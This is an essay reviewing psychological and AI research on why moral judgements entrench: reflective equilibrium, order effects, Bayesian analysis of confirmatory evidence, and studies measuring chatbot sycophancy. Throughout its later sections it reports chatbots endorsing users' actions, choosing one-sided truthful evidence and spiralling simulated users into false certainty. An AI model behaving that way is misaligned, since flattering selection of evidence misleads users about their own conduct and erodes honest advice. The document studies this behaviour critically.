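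Moral convictions are hard to change. Luttrell and Togans (2021) summarise studies in which people with such convictions yielded less to group pressure and were less swayed by arguments, even after researchers controlled for other signs of a strong attitude. In one of these studies, described in The Jury Expert, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka put people under social pressure to rethink their opinion of torture. The more participants saw that opinion as a matter of morality, the less likely they were to change it.

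People who see an opinion as moral may hold on to it simply because they have better reasons for it. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and two colleagues therefore assigned the moral label to people's views themselves, in experiments described in Ohio State University's *To strengthen an opinion, simply say it is based on morality* (2016). In one experiment, 183 students read an essay in favour of a new exam for final-year students and wrote down their thoughts. The researchers then told some students that their views were based on morality, and others that their views were based on a different value, such as tradition. Those given the moral label were more willing to act on their views. In two further experiments, people given the moral label also changed their views less after reading a persuasive message.

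The label contained no information about whether the exam was a good idea, so it did not justify the extra firmness. Such firmness can still be useful. Someone who opposes torture in a room full of people who approve of it is right to hold out, and seeing the matter as a moral one helps her do so. But it would make her just as firm if she were the only one in favour. A chatbot could attach the label without trying to persuade anyone, for instance by calling the manager's awkward day at work a question of integrity.

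### Reasons that arrive after a choice

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, tested how considering reasons affects a moral choice a person has already made. Participants read dilemmas and chose between two options. They then examined reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both, and chose again. People who saw only opposing reasons switched more often than people who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small, and most people in every group kept their first choice. That choice accounted for most of the variance in the final decision, and the reasons accounted for relatively little.

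Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably than the reasons against it, which is a form of biased assimilation. They did so whether or not they said reasoning had led them to their choice.

Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019) measured these effects more exactly in a follow-up on policy issues, *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*. They gave each of 3,001 people in the United States one of five topics: fracking, animal testing, drone strikes, the gold standard or standardised testing in schools. They chose these topics because many people were unlikely to have settled opinions on them. Participants supported or opposed a policy, rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, and then rated eight reasons for their side, eight against it, or all sixteen. Finally, they chose a side and rated their confidence again.

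| Reasons rated | Changed position | Average change in confidence among those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Own side only | about 2% | +0.73 |
| Both sides | 8.5% | +0.36 |
| Other side only | about 19% | −0.11 |

(The 2% and 19% assume that the two groups who saw one side were the same size.)

Reasons had some effect, since people who saw only the opposing case switched about twice as often as people who saw both cases. The opposing reasons did not make people more confident of their original view on any of the five topics.

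The middle row shows a worrying result, that people became surer after reading a balanced set of reasons, but it is weaker evidence of entrenchment than it looks. The average leaves out the 85 people who switched. The opposing reasons had presumably shaken them most, so leaving them out raises the average change. No group answered twice without reading anything, so some of the rise may come from being asked again. The rise was also smallest on the two most clearly moral topics, at 0.19 for drone strikes and 0.12 for animal testing, compared with 0.62 for the gold standard. The animal-testing figure could be chance, and the drone-strike result disappeared once the researchers allowed for what people already knew and how many of the reasons were new to them.

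The evidence for biased ratings is stronger. People who kept their position rated reasons for their own side about 1.8 points higher than reasons for the other side, on a scale from 1 to 9. Even those who said they had no reason for their first choice favoured their own side by about 1.4 points. Stanley and colleagues conclude that people were defending a choice they had already made.

People's values could also explain these numbers. A person who cares a great deal about animals will probably oppose animal testing on instinct and then give a high score to reasons that mention suffering. Her values produced both the choice and the scores, so the choice need not have distorted the scores. To rule this out, a researcher would have to assign people a position unrelated to their values. The debating tournaments and the surveys with secretly altered answers both did this, and people moved towards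 a position that was not theirs. Part of the bias in Stanley's experiments is therefore probably real too.

Moral judgements that people keep after seeing sixteen reasons are not especially stable in other settings. On an average dilemma, about 14% of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants changed sides within a week, with no new reasons. Tests of open-mindedness, enjoyment of thinking and readiness to question an intuitive answer did not predict who would change. The materials differ too much for an exact comparison with Stanley's 8.5%, but it is odd that people changed their minds at least as often after a week without new arguments as they did after a page of them. One explanation is that people in a single session remember their first answer and want to stand by it, while many have forgotten it a week later.

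Stanley and colleagues similarly suspect that stating a position makes it harder to leave, because the person would have to admit she was wrong. They propose testing whether people weigh reasons more fairly if nobody asks for their position at the start. Conversations about personal dilemmas usually begin with the person stating a position. In her first message, the manager said what she had done and why. The Socratic machine that Lara and Deckers proposed would also ask for the user's answer before questioning her.

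Someone who keeps a moral judgement under questioning may have a reason that the questioner has not taken into account. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. At first, 20% said this was all right. An interviewer then rejected the others' justifications one after another, and the figure rose only to 32%. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that feelings produce moral judgements and reasons come afterwards.

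Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggest that many of these people were condemning a risk. Most of us similarly blame drunk drivers who get home safely, even though they harmed nobody. In an experiment with 238 people, those who thought harm had been more likely judged the act more wrong. The correlation was 0.64 for a version of the story about cousins and 0.42 for one about eating human flesh. When the researchers drew attention to harms that could have happened, people's judgements became harsher. A friend who tells the manager that she was wrong even if the client lost nothing could likewise be condemning the risk she took, because she couldn't have known that he would lose nothing.

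### When reflection does change a judgement

In 2012, Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene used the story of the brother and sister to show that a good argument can change people's moral judgements if they take time over it. Participants read one of two defences of the siblings. The poor one was that making love increases the amount of love in the world. The better one was that humans evolved to feel disgust at incest because inbreeding harms children, so the disgust is no guide to a case in which the couple used contraception. The better argument had no advantage among participants who gave their verdict at once, but it made those who had to wait two minutes more accepting of what the siblings had done.

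A conflict with a person's own judgement can change their moral beliefs more effectively than an argument from someone else. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, started with a principle most people accept, that in matters of life and death one should do whatever saves the most lives. They gave participants a dilemma in which following the principle would mean doing something nearly everyone rejects. Participants rejected it too, and afterwards they endorsed the principle less strongly. The change was still there several hours later.

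In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) looked at reasons that people consider before they decide. Their participants judged 48 dilemmas, which were 12 stories in four versions each. The versions varied whether acting would do more good than harm, and whether a moral norm required or forbade the action. The researchers compared each person's answers across versions to separate how far she responded to consequences, how far she responded to norms, and how far she just preferred to do nothing. In the first experiment, 82 people had to think of reasons that would justify their answers, and 83 had to follow their gut reaction.

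Participants who thought of reasons responded more to norms. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports the same result in two further experiments, with 249 and 503 participants. The extra time people took did not explain the increase. In the last experiment, people who reflected on their intuitions instead of on reasons did not respond more to norms, so what people thought about mattered more than whether they paused. But responding more to norms is not necessarily an improvement. The manager faces norms of both candour and loyalty, and thinking about norms in general would not tell her which should take priority.

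These experiments conflict with Stanley's less than they appear to, because they mostly address different questions. In the studies by Paxton and by Ng, participants had not committed to an answer before they received reasons, whereas Stanley's participants had already decided, as Ng and colleagues note. The measures also differ. Stanley recorded which of two options people chose, so someone who went from very sure to barely sure would count as unchanged. Horne, Powell and Hummel recorded how strongly people agreed with a principle, which picks up much smaller shifts.

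Horne's participants did revise a belief they already held, probably in part because the objection came from their own judgement about a case. They could not dismiss it without withdrawing that judgement, whereas Stanley's participants could give an opposing reason a low score and move on.

New context or teaching can shift a settled view. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* reports that people revised their judgement of an action when they learned more about its context, although well-known biases, such as a preference for what one has already chosen, work against this. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, found that teaching philosophy can also change moral views. A philosophy course gives students much more than a page of reasons, and it also makes them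 less inclined to trust their first reaction.

Horne's result is also worrying, because participants believed less in a principle after it clashed with their judgement about a particular case. The manager believes in being honest with clients but also believes she was right to keep quiet. If she responds as Horne's participants did, she will notice the conflict and believe a little less in honesty.

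### How consistency can preserve a mistake

Many philosophers would nevertheless tell her to look for such conflicts and resolve them until her principles and judgements fit together, a state John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. When two clash, she revises whichever she has less reason to keep. No belief is exempt from revision, and she doesn't need an unquestionable truth to begin.

The manager once called a supplier dishonest for hiding a fault from her. She now believes that she was right to hide the error, that the supplier was wrong to hide the fault, and that the two cases are alike in every way that matters. These beliefs cannot all be true, so she has to drop one, and she may drop the one she is least attached to.

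Before the chat, her attachment to the three beliefs might be 60, 80 and 70 out of 100. She gives up the belief that she was right to hide the error because it is the weakest. She decides to tell the client and take the blame herself, which protects her colleague without deceiving anyone and leaves her views consistent.

After the chat, the same three numbers might be 90, 80 and 70. Her weakest belief is now that the cases are alike, so she looks for a difference and soon finds one. The supplier's fault could have halted a project, while her own error, she believes, hurt nobody. She then adopts the principle that a professional may correct an error quietly if it has done no harm and admitting it would have far too severe consequences for someone. These beliefs are also consistent. But if the wrong figure led the client to turn down a cheaper bid, her error did do harm, and her silence was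 wrong even by her new principle. Making her beliefs consistent did not reveal this, because she never checked whether anyone was hurt. She also now has a principle that supports her mistake, and she may apply it the next time something goes wrong.

Defenders of the method can appeal to Norman Daniels's argument for a wide reflective equilibrium, in which a person also considers the relevant facts, the best rival theories and what she knows about the reliability of her own judgement. The manager would then have to find out what happened to the client and ask why her attachment to one belief rose by half in a single evening. This is a good answer when the mistake is factual. But if the client really lost nothing, the manager could know all the facts and still reach either endpoint, depending on how strongly she held each belief when she started to compare them.

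The order in which a person meets considerations can matter for the same reason. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on moral reflection, describes how this could happen. If a person grows more attached to her principles each time she makes her views consistent, the considerations she meets early will shape how she treats later ones. The manager's chat began with her colleague's probation. By the time the client's interests came up, if they did, she may already have settled on an account that left them out.

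Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman showed in 2012 that the order in which people consider moral scenarios affects even professional philosophers' judgements. They gave pairs of scenarios to philosophers and two comparison groups, varying which scenario came first. In one kind of pair, a person could save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man into its path in one scenario, and by switching it onto a track where it would kill one person in the other. People who considered pushing first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. Order affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as those of the comparison groups.

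Afterwards, the researchers asked about general principles, such as whether it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect. The order of the earlier scenarios substantially affected which principles the philosophers endorsed. Order has no bearing on whether a principle is true, so where it alone separated those who accepted a principle from those who rejected it, one group must have been mistaken, though the experiment doesn't show which.

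In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made people wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. The effects of order and wording did not shrink. They were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue, or among those who said they already had a stable opinion on it. Wanting to be consistent may contribute to the order effect, since someone who has just condemned pushing the man has to find a difference between the cases or condemn flipping the switch as well.

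### Advisors that extend a user's own values

Leuenberger argued in 2025 that personalised moral advisors would deepen this dependence on starting points, because they extrapolate conservatively from a user's existing commitments. If an advisor has learned from ten years of the manager's emails and decisions, and she has nearly always sided with her staff, its best guess is that she would endorse doing so again. People sometimes break with what they used to value, perhaps after an illness or a new friendship, but their past choices give little indication of when or how they will. An advisor that predicts well will therefore seldom recommend a break. If the manager follows its advice, her decision is added to the record, and the next prediction will lean further the same way.

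The best reply is that people ought to reason from their own values, since they have nowhere else to start. If the advisor pushed the manager beyond her commitments, someone would have to choose the direction, probably the company that built the advisor. Holding on to a conviction is also not a fault in itself. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* contrasts conservative reflection, in which a person guards some of her views, with open-minded reflection, in which she tries to learn as much as she can before forming any. It argues that neither is best for everyone. A person who never forms convictions may never finish reflecting, but the essay also advises nearly everyone against either extreme.

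This reply justifies starting from the manager's values, but it does not justify predicting her next step from her previous ones. Her anger at the supplier who deceived her is also part of her values, and it counts against what she did. An advisor could mention the supplier while she was only 60% certain, confronting her with a conflict between her own judgements, much as Horne, Powell and Hummel did with their participants. She might still explain the conflict away, but she would have to do so before an hour of talk had made one side of it much stronger.

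The approach works only when a person's commitments conflict with one another or with their judgement. If the manager had never minded being deceived, and thought that suppliers and clients should look after themselves, her commitments would be consistent with one another and with her silence. An advisor that drew only on those commitments would have no objection to raise. To raise one, it would have to introduce a fact she did not know or the view of someone who disagreed with her.

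## How agreeable evidence misleads even a rational user

An advisor that gives the manager new facts can still mislead her through confirmatory sampling, which means choosing examples or considerations because they fit the view a user has stated. Every item may be true, and she may draw exactly the conclusion the items would support if the advisor had chosen them fairly. Thinking harder about each item will not help her, because the problem is how the items were selected.

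### What Bayes' rule requires

Bayes' rule specifies how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. To get the new probability of a hypothesis, multiply its old probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divide by the overall chance of seeing that evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and data *d*:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) ÷ P(*d*)

The arithmetic is easier with odds. The manager assigns a probability of 0.6 to "it was permissible to keep quiet", so her odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. For each piece of evidence, she multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if keeping quiet was permissible divided by its probability if it was not.

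Suppose that considerations come up one at a time, and that each has a 0.7 chance of favouring her if keeping quiet was permissible and a 0.4 chance if it was not. These numbers are invented, but any similar pair would show the same effect. A favourable consideration multiplies her odds that keeping quiet was permissible by 0.7 ÷ 0.4, or 1.75, which raises her confidence from 60% to 72%. An unfavourable one multiplies those odds by 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 0.5, which lowers her confidence from 60% to 43%.

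Suppose that she was wrong and that the chatbot picks ten considerations fairly. Typically four favour her view and six count against it. Her odds become 1.5 × 1.75⁴ × 0.5⁶, or about 0.22, and her certainty falls to about 18%. A confirmatory chatbot instead assumes she is right and picks the mix expected in that case, typically seven for her view and three against. Her odds become 1.5 × 1.75⁷ × 0.5³, or about 9.4, and her certainty rises to about 90%. Individual conversations would vary around these figures, which correspond to the average log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, to which each consideration adds or subtracts a fixed amount).

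She followed Bayes' rule both times. Her mistake in the second conversation was to assume that the considerations reflected the facts, when they reflected her opening message. She would find this hard to spot, because three of the ten points went against her and an honest chatbot would have produced the same mix if she had been right. Ten favourable points out of ten would have raised her confidence above 99%, but might have made her suspicious.

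If she knows that the chatbot matched its considerations to her stated view, she would have seen the same mix whether she was right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and she should stay at 60%.

### Surer, but no closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths generalized this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. When the data come from the user's hypothesis instead of the world, a Bayesian user becomes more confident in that hypothesis on average, but users as a group get no closer to the truth.

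Imagine 100 managers in the same situation, each 60% certain that she acted permissibly. Suppose the chance that a person voices a view roughly matches her certainty in it, so 60 tell the chatbot they were right and 40 tell it they were wrong. Each then receives one consideration that fits what she said. Average certainty of having been right rises to 64% among the 60 and falls to 55% among the 40. The average over all 100 is still about 60%.

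This holds for any numbers. If *h*\* is the hypothesis a user voices, the average new belief in *h* is the sum, over every *h*\* and every *d*, of P(*h*\*) × P(*d* | *h*\*) × P(*h* | *d*). Summing P(*h*\*) × P(*d* | *h*\*) over the hypotheses gives P(*d*), the probability the user assigns to seeing *d*. The average is therefore the sum of P(*d*) × P(*h* | *d*) over every *d*, which equals P(*h*), the belief everyone started with. With enough messages, about 60 managers end up practically certain that they were right and 40 practically certain that they were wrong, whether or not it was permissible to keep quiet.

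The average stays the same only because people voice their views in proportion to their beliefs. If all 100 managers led with the view they thought more likely, the average would rise to 64% after one consideration. They would be no better informed, because the average would rise just as much if that view were wrong.

### The number puzzle

To test the theory, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of a puzzle published by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960, in which people try to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was "even numbers", but the sequence suggests narrower rules, such as numbers that go up by two. Participants exchanged guesses and examples with an AI system in one of five conditions, and rated how likely their guess was to be right.

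With the default chatbot, which had no special instructions about confirming or challenging guesses, 5.9% of people discovered the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that obeyed it. Between the first and third rounds, confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and fell by 56.8 points with the random sequences. The random sequences made people doubt their guesses, even though most still didn't find the rule. For example, someone who thinks the numbers go up by two can see that she is wrong from a single sequence like 8, 2, 44.

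The default chatbot's examples fitted both the true rule and the user's guess, so it had not lied. It behaved much like a chatbot explicitly instructed to confirm, which raised confidence by 9.5 points. The two did not differ significantly, and a further test found them equivalent to within about 11 points. Batista and Griffiths suggest several causes that their experiment cannot separate. A model may treat a guess as a request for verification, or training may have made it more agreeable because people rate agreement more highly.

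Disconfirming feedback lowered confidence by 20.6 points. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence fell by 15.8 points, compared with a rise of 10.5 under confirming feedback. But those who received disconfirming feedback did not discover the rule significantly more often than those who received confirming feedback. Examples chosen to contradict a guess still depend on the guess, so they may show someone that she is wrong without giving her much idea of what is right. Dropout also differed across conditions, so the people who finished may not have been fully comparable.

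A number puzzle has low stakes, and people have no long-held attachment to a rule like "goes up by two". But the selection of evidence may matter on weightier subjects too. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an experiment in which one-sided facts contributed more to people's certainty than validation did.

### Spirals in simulated users

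In the 100-manager example, each user voices a view once. In a real chat, a user keeps talking, and what she writes next depends on what the chatbot has just told her. Chandra and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to try to explain reports of users who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long chatbot conversations.

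A simulated user starts out thinking a true and a false hypothesis are equally likely. In each round she expresses an opinion, the chatbot replies with a piece of data, and she updates by Bayes' rule. With probability π, the chatbot chooses the reply that best validates her opinion, and otherwise it replies impartially. If early replies happen to push her towards the false hypothesis, she becomes more likely to voice it, and the chatbot then tends to give her more data supporting it. In some runs she ends up almost certain of the false hypothesis, and this happens more often as π rises.

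Chandra and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a chatbot that could choose which facts to present but could not invent any. It misled fewer users than chatbots that could fabricate, but even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic (π = 0.1), users spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot.

The second user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was as she went along. She went wrong much less often than the trusting user at every level of π. Moderate flattery was the most dangerous. Her error rate was significantly above the baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, but fell from 0.6 upwards, where the pattern became obvious. She could recognize heavy flattery, but it gave her no reliable evidence about the right answer, so her confidence stayed near 50%.

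With the remedies combined, users were safer than if they had been trusting, but the rate of spirals still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. The suspicious user did worse with the truthful chatbot than with the one that could fabricate. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective truths are harder to detect statistically than fabrications. The manager could therefore find it harder to notice when a chatbot is misleading them if it has a good record on facts.

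The trusting user is an "ideal Bayesian" only in the sense that she calculates perfectly from a false belief about the chatbot. The suspicious user has no such false belief, but she can still go wrong because her caution fits the whole range of chatbots she might meet. If chatbots were as varied as she assumes, she would be wrong about once in every hundred times that she was 99% certain. With one particular chatbot, perhaps a mild flatterer, she can be wrong more often.

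Real people do not calculate like this, and distrust can itself cause bias. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* proves that, under some conditions, a person who only partly trusts a source will drift on average towards the view she already favoured.

In the model of *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), the level of trust affects the strength of the drift but not its form. A warning that only makes the manager wary could therefore still leave her more inclined toward the view she already favoured. Evidence from outside the conversation seems more promising. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which builds on the simulations of spiralling, models a user with two stable states, one of them deluded, and finds that real outside evidence can move her out of the deluded state.

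### Changes of mind that someone could predict

Confirmatory sampling fails the martingale test, which underlies the Martingale Score and requires that an honest reasoner be unable to predict which way her belief will move next. When the manager's belief is at 60%, she should expect the next consideration to favour her view with probability 0.58 (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4). With that probability, the two possible moves, up to 72% or down to 43%, average out at 60%. But a confirmatory chatbot will favour her view with probability 0.7, so her belief will rise to 64% on average, and anyone who knows how the chatbot works can predict the rise.

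The test can miss this if a researcher records only how certain people were beforehand. The average among the 100 managers did not move, so their prior certainty predicted nothing, but the view each manager had voiced did predict her change. An experiment on chatbot conversations about moral questions should therefore also record what users told the chatbot.

Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* gives a political example with the same structure. Nathan is 50% certain that abortion is wrong and 50% certain that guns increase safety, and he sees no link between the two claims. He is about to become politically engaged and cannot tell which side he will join. But he knows that most people accept both claims or reject both, so he can predict that he will become more certain that the claims are either both true or both false. On Dorst's figures, his expected certainty of this rises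 from 50% to at least 56%.

Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that a predictable change in belief does not always mean that someone has reasoned badly, because evidence can be ambiguous. Suppose you have to judge whether a word with missing letters can be completed. If you find a word that fits, you know the answer is yes. If you don't, you may have missed one, so you should stay near 50%. Your confidence that the word can be completed will rise on average, yet each search can be expected to make you more accurate.

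The manager's search for a justification is partly like the word puzzle. She recognises a good justification when she finds one, and when she finds none, she can suppose she hasn't looked hard enough. But unlike finding a word, which solves the puzzle, finding a justification doesn't settle whether she should have told the client. Dorst's argument makes a predictable rise in her certainty weaker evidence of entrenchment, but it doesn't justify a rise that comes from searching for reasons on only one side.

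### Entrenchment in the models' own reasoning

A chatbot may also lean further towards its own first answer as it reasons, and then pass the result on to the user. He et al. measured this with the slope described earlier, which is positive when beliefs become entrenched. A second model read each reasoning trace and estimated the first model's belief at every step. When models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject.

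The problem was worse on questions about values, which came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post strongly held opinions and invite counterarguments. The average score was 0.103 on these questions, compared with 0.037 for forecasting. A score of 0.1 means that if a model starts at 90% on one question and 50% on another, the first belief will, on average, move up by about 4 points more than the second at each step. In forecasting, even a score of about 0.04 coincided with predictions worse than a coin flip.

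Telling models to consider that they might be wrong hardly helped, since the average score across subjects was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 without it. Having two copies of a model debate helped more, and the average score for debates on the forum questions was about 0.07.

These models were from 2025, and the finding does not extend to every task. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on choosing experiments, such as which proteins or chemical reactions to try next. The models changed their beliefs too much as results came in, which is the opposite of entrenchment.

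Akke and colleagues also corrected the score for measurement error. In their simulation, this error gave a perfectly rational reasoner a score of −0.035, and correcting for it with the belief from one step earlier changed the score to 0.002. The positive scores on moral questions are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. To apply the same correction to people, a researcher would need to ask for their view one extra time.

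Other results, however, suggest entrenchment. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models reasoning problems in which later information could overturn an earlier conclusion, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type. Extended thinking suppressed the bias in one model. The contrast with the biochemical tasks may arise because He and colleagues mainly studied models reasoning without new evidence, whereas Akke's models had new data at each step.

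In a conversation about a moral question, a model relies mostly on the user's account. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that a model may also treat the user's stated belief as evidence. Some of that is reasonable because the manager, unlike the model, knows her client. But if the model agrees partly because she sounded sure, and she then treats its agreement as a second opinion, she counts her own opinion twice.

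### Can moral considerations be samples?

It is doubtful that the manager's considerations behave like coin tosses, though the example has treated them that way so far. A coin has some chance of landing heads, but no similar chance process produces the fact that her colleague is on probation, which is true whether or not it was permissible to keep quiet. Many philosophers also think that if an act is wrong, it would be wrong in any situation exactly like it. If they are right, silence cannot be permissible in some of a set of identical situations and wrong in others, so there is no such set in which to count how often considerations favour her in each case. The 0.7 and 0.4 can at most describe what she expects to find if silence was permissible and if it was not, before she knows which is true.

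Arguments raise a further difficulty because the ideal reasoner of standard Bayesian theory has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows. Such a reasoner could learn something from phoning the client, but not from an argument. Much of what the manager got from her hour in the chat was arguments.

A user also cannot simply count considerations. If the client turned down a cheaper bid, that one fact might outweigh seven points in her favour. The points also overlap, since the colleague's probation, his career and her duty to her team are largely the same reason. The calculation that took her to 90% treated seven favourable points as independent. If they were three points in different words, the same calculation gives 50%. This error is easy to make because a chatbot can reword a reason as often as she likes.

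The analysis still applies in full to the factual claims on which moral views rest. One can sample, for example, how clients react when a consultant admits an error. If the chatbot mentions only the cases that ended in a lost contract, she will overestimate how often admitting an error loses a contract, just as the people with the number puzzle overestimated the chance that their guesses were right. Similarly, if it cites only managers who would have kept quiet, she will overestimate how common that opinion is.

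The advice to stay at 60% is too strict when the chatbot gives her arguments, because she can examine an argument herself, and its quality does not depend on why the chatbot chose it. Even a chatbot that flatters her may give her a good argument she had missed, and she should then adjust her confidence. But she cannot take the lack of good objections in the chat as a sign that none exist. If the chatbot would have written an equally persuasive case for telling the client had she leaned that way, she learns almost nothing about which case is stronger from its persuasive case for silence.

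## What happens when chatbots endorse users' moral judgements

Most chatbots lean towards whichever side the user seems to favour. This is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than the situation warrants. A chatbot can be sycophantic even when it contradicts what the user has said. If the manager typed that she thought she had done something wrong, for example, it could reply that she had done what was right for her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a reply like this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* to explain social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms a user's actions or self-image.

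### Why training on approval produces agreement

Developers first train a chatbot's language model to predict text, then train it further on human feedback. People compare replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and developers train the chatbot to write replies that the second model scores highly. If people choose agreeable replies slightly more often than the replies deserve, the chatbot learns to agree. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* adds that assuming the user is right makes a reply look more helpful, so training for helpfulness can unintentionally produce sycophancy.

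Moral questions probably make the problem worse. Suppose a rater sees the manager's message with two replies, one praising her for shielding a junior colleague and one asking whether the client had used the wrong figure. If she had asked an arithmetic question, the rater could check the answer. Here he can't ask the client, so he has little to go on except which reply he would rather receive.

*Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* recounts how OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 that users soon found unusually agreeable. The company withdrew the update and later explained that it had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

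Training a chatbot to sound warmer can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared ordinary models with warmer versions. The researchers asked each question once plainly and once with a user's mistaken answer attached, which let them separate errors that suited the user from errors the model would have made anyway. According to Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, a chatbot that stores details about a user may also come to mirror her views, so tests that use a single message could understate how much a chatbot would agree with the manager in an hour-long chat.

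### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 3,027 requests for advice to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They counted how often replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, excluding replies that took no clear position. People endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the models did so 49% more often, where 49% is the difference in percentage points. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the gap for individual models at between 38 and 55 points, so even the least agreeable model endorsed more than three-quarters of the actions it took a position on.

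The human replies came from professional advice columnists and top-voted answers on Reddit, according to an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The manager's friends might be gentler than a columnist, so the gap between a chatbot and the people she would ask could be smaller than 49 points.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had condemned the writer, so the human endorsement rate was 0% by design. The models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. A thoughtful adviser who sometimes disagreed with Reddit would also score above zero, though probably nowhere near 51%. The result held when the researchers used paid raters instead of the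 forum's votes.

A third set of 6,560 statements described potentially harmful acts, some of them similar to the manager's. One person considered lying about when some documents had been sent, and another considered pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. The typical model took a clear position on about 1,430 of the statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set.

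Another test depends less on outside judges. ELEPHANT, a benchmark that several of the same researchers built, includes conflicts described twice, once from each side. A model that finds whoever is writing blameless will find both people blameless. *When the market asks no price* reports that models did this 48% of the time. Both people in a quarrel can be blameless, so some of these judgements may be fair. But if the manager and her client each described the forecast to the same chatbot, and it told each of them they had done nothing wrong, neither would have learned much from its answer.

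Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran the two-sided test on a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which cleared both sides in about 25% of 1,591 conflicts. This may reflect progress since the earlier models, but one small model is weak evidence of a trend. The model remained agreeable on other measures, accepting the user's framing of a situation in about half its replies. On three sets of opinion questions, it chose the answer matching the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

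Naveed and Fain then instructed the same model to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the instructed version ended up correct 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default version. The two versions scored almost the same on a general knowledge test without such pressure, so the default version evidently had much of the knowledge it needed but switched to wrong answers when the user objected.

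These tests all use messages that researchers selected. Anthropic's study of disempowerment examined about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for distorted value judgements in roughly 1 in 2,100. This figure counts conversations that could have pulled someone away from their own values, whether or not they did. Most conversations have nothing to do with morality, so the rate among those that do must be higher. If all the severe cases fell among the 6% or so of conversations in which people ask what to do in their own lives, the rate there would be about 1 in 125. That is a rough upper limit, since Anthropic took the two figures from different samples and some of the cases surely arose in other kinds of conversation.

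### Experiments on conflicts with other people

Cheng and colleagues next tested how endorsement affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post about a conflict. Readers had condemned the post's writer, but GPT-4o had supported the writer. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's actions, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Answering as the writer, participants also rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

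In the last experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a live chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be either endorsing or critical. The endorsing version approved of people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling in the right | Change in willingness to repair |
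|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" label | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

(The ratings ran from 1 to 7. Each change compares people who met endorsement with people who met criticism.)

The percentages make the effect look larger than the underlying ratings do. In the live chat, the 25% difference is between an average rating of about 5.2 with the endorsing chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. A one-point difference is substantial after a short conversation about a real quarrel, but the endorsing chatbot had not convinced most people that they were wholly blameless.

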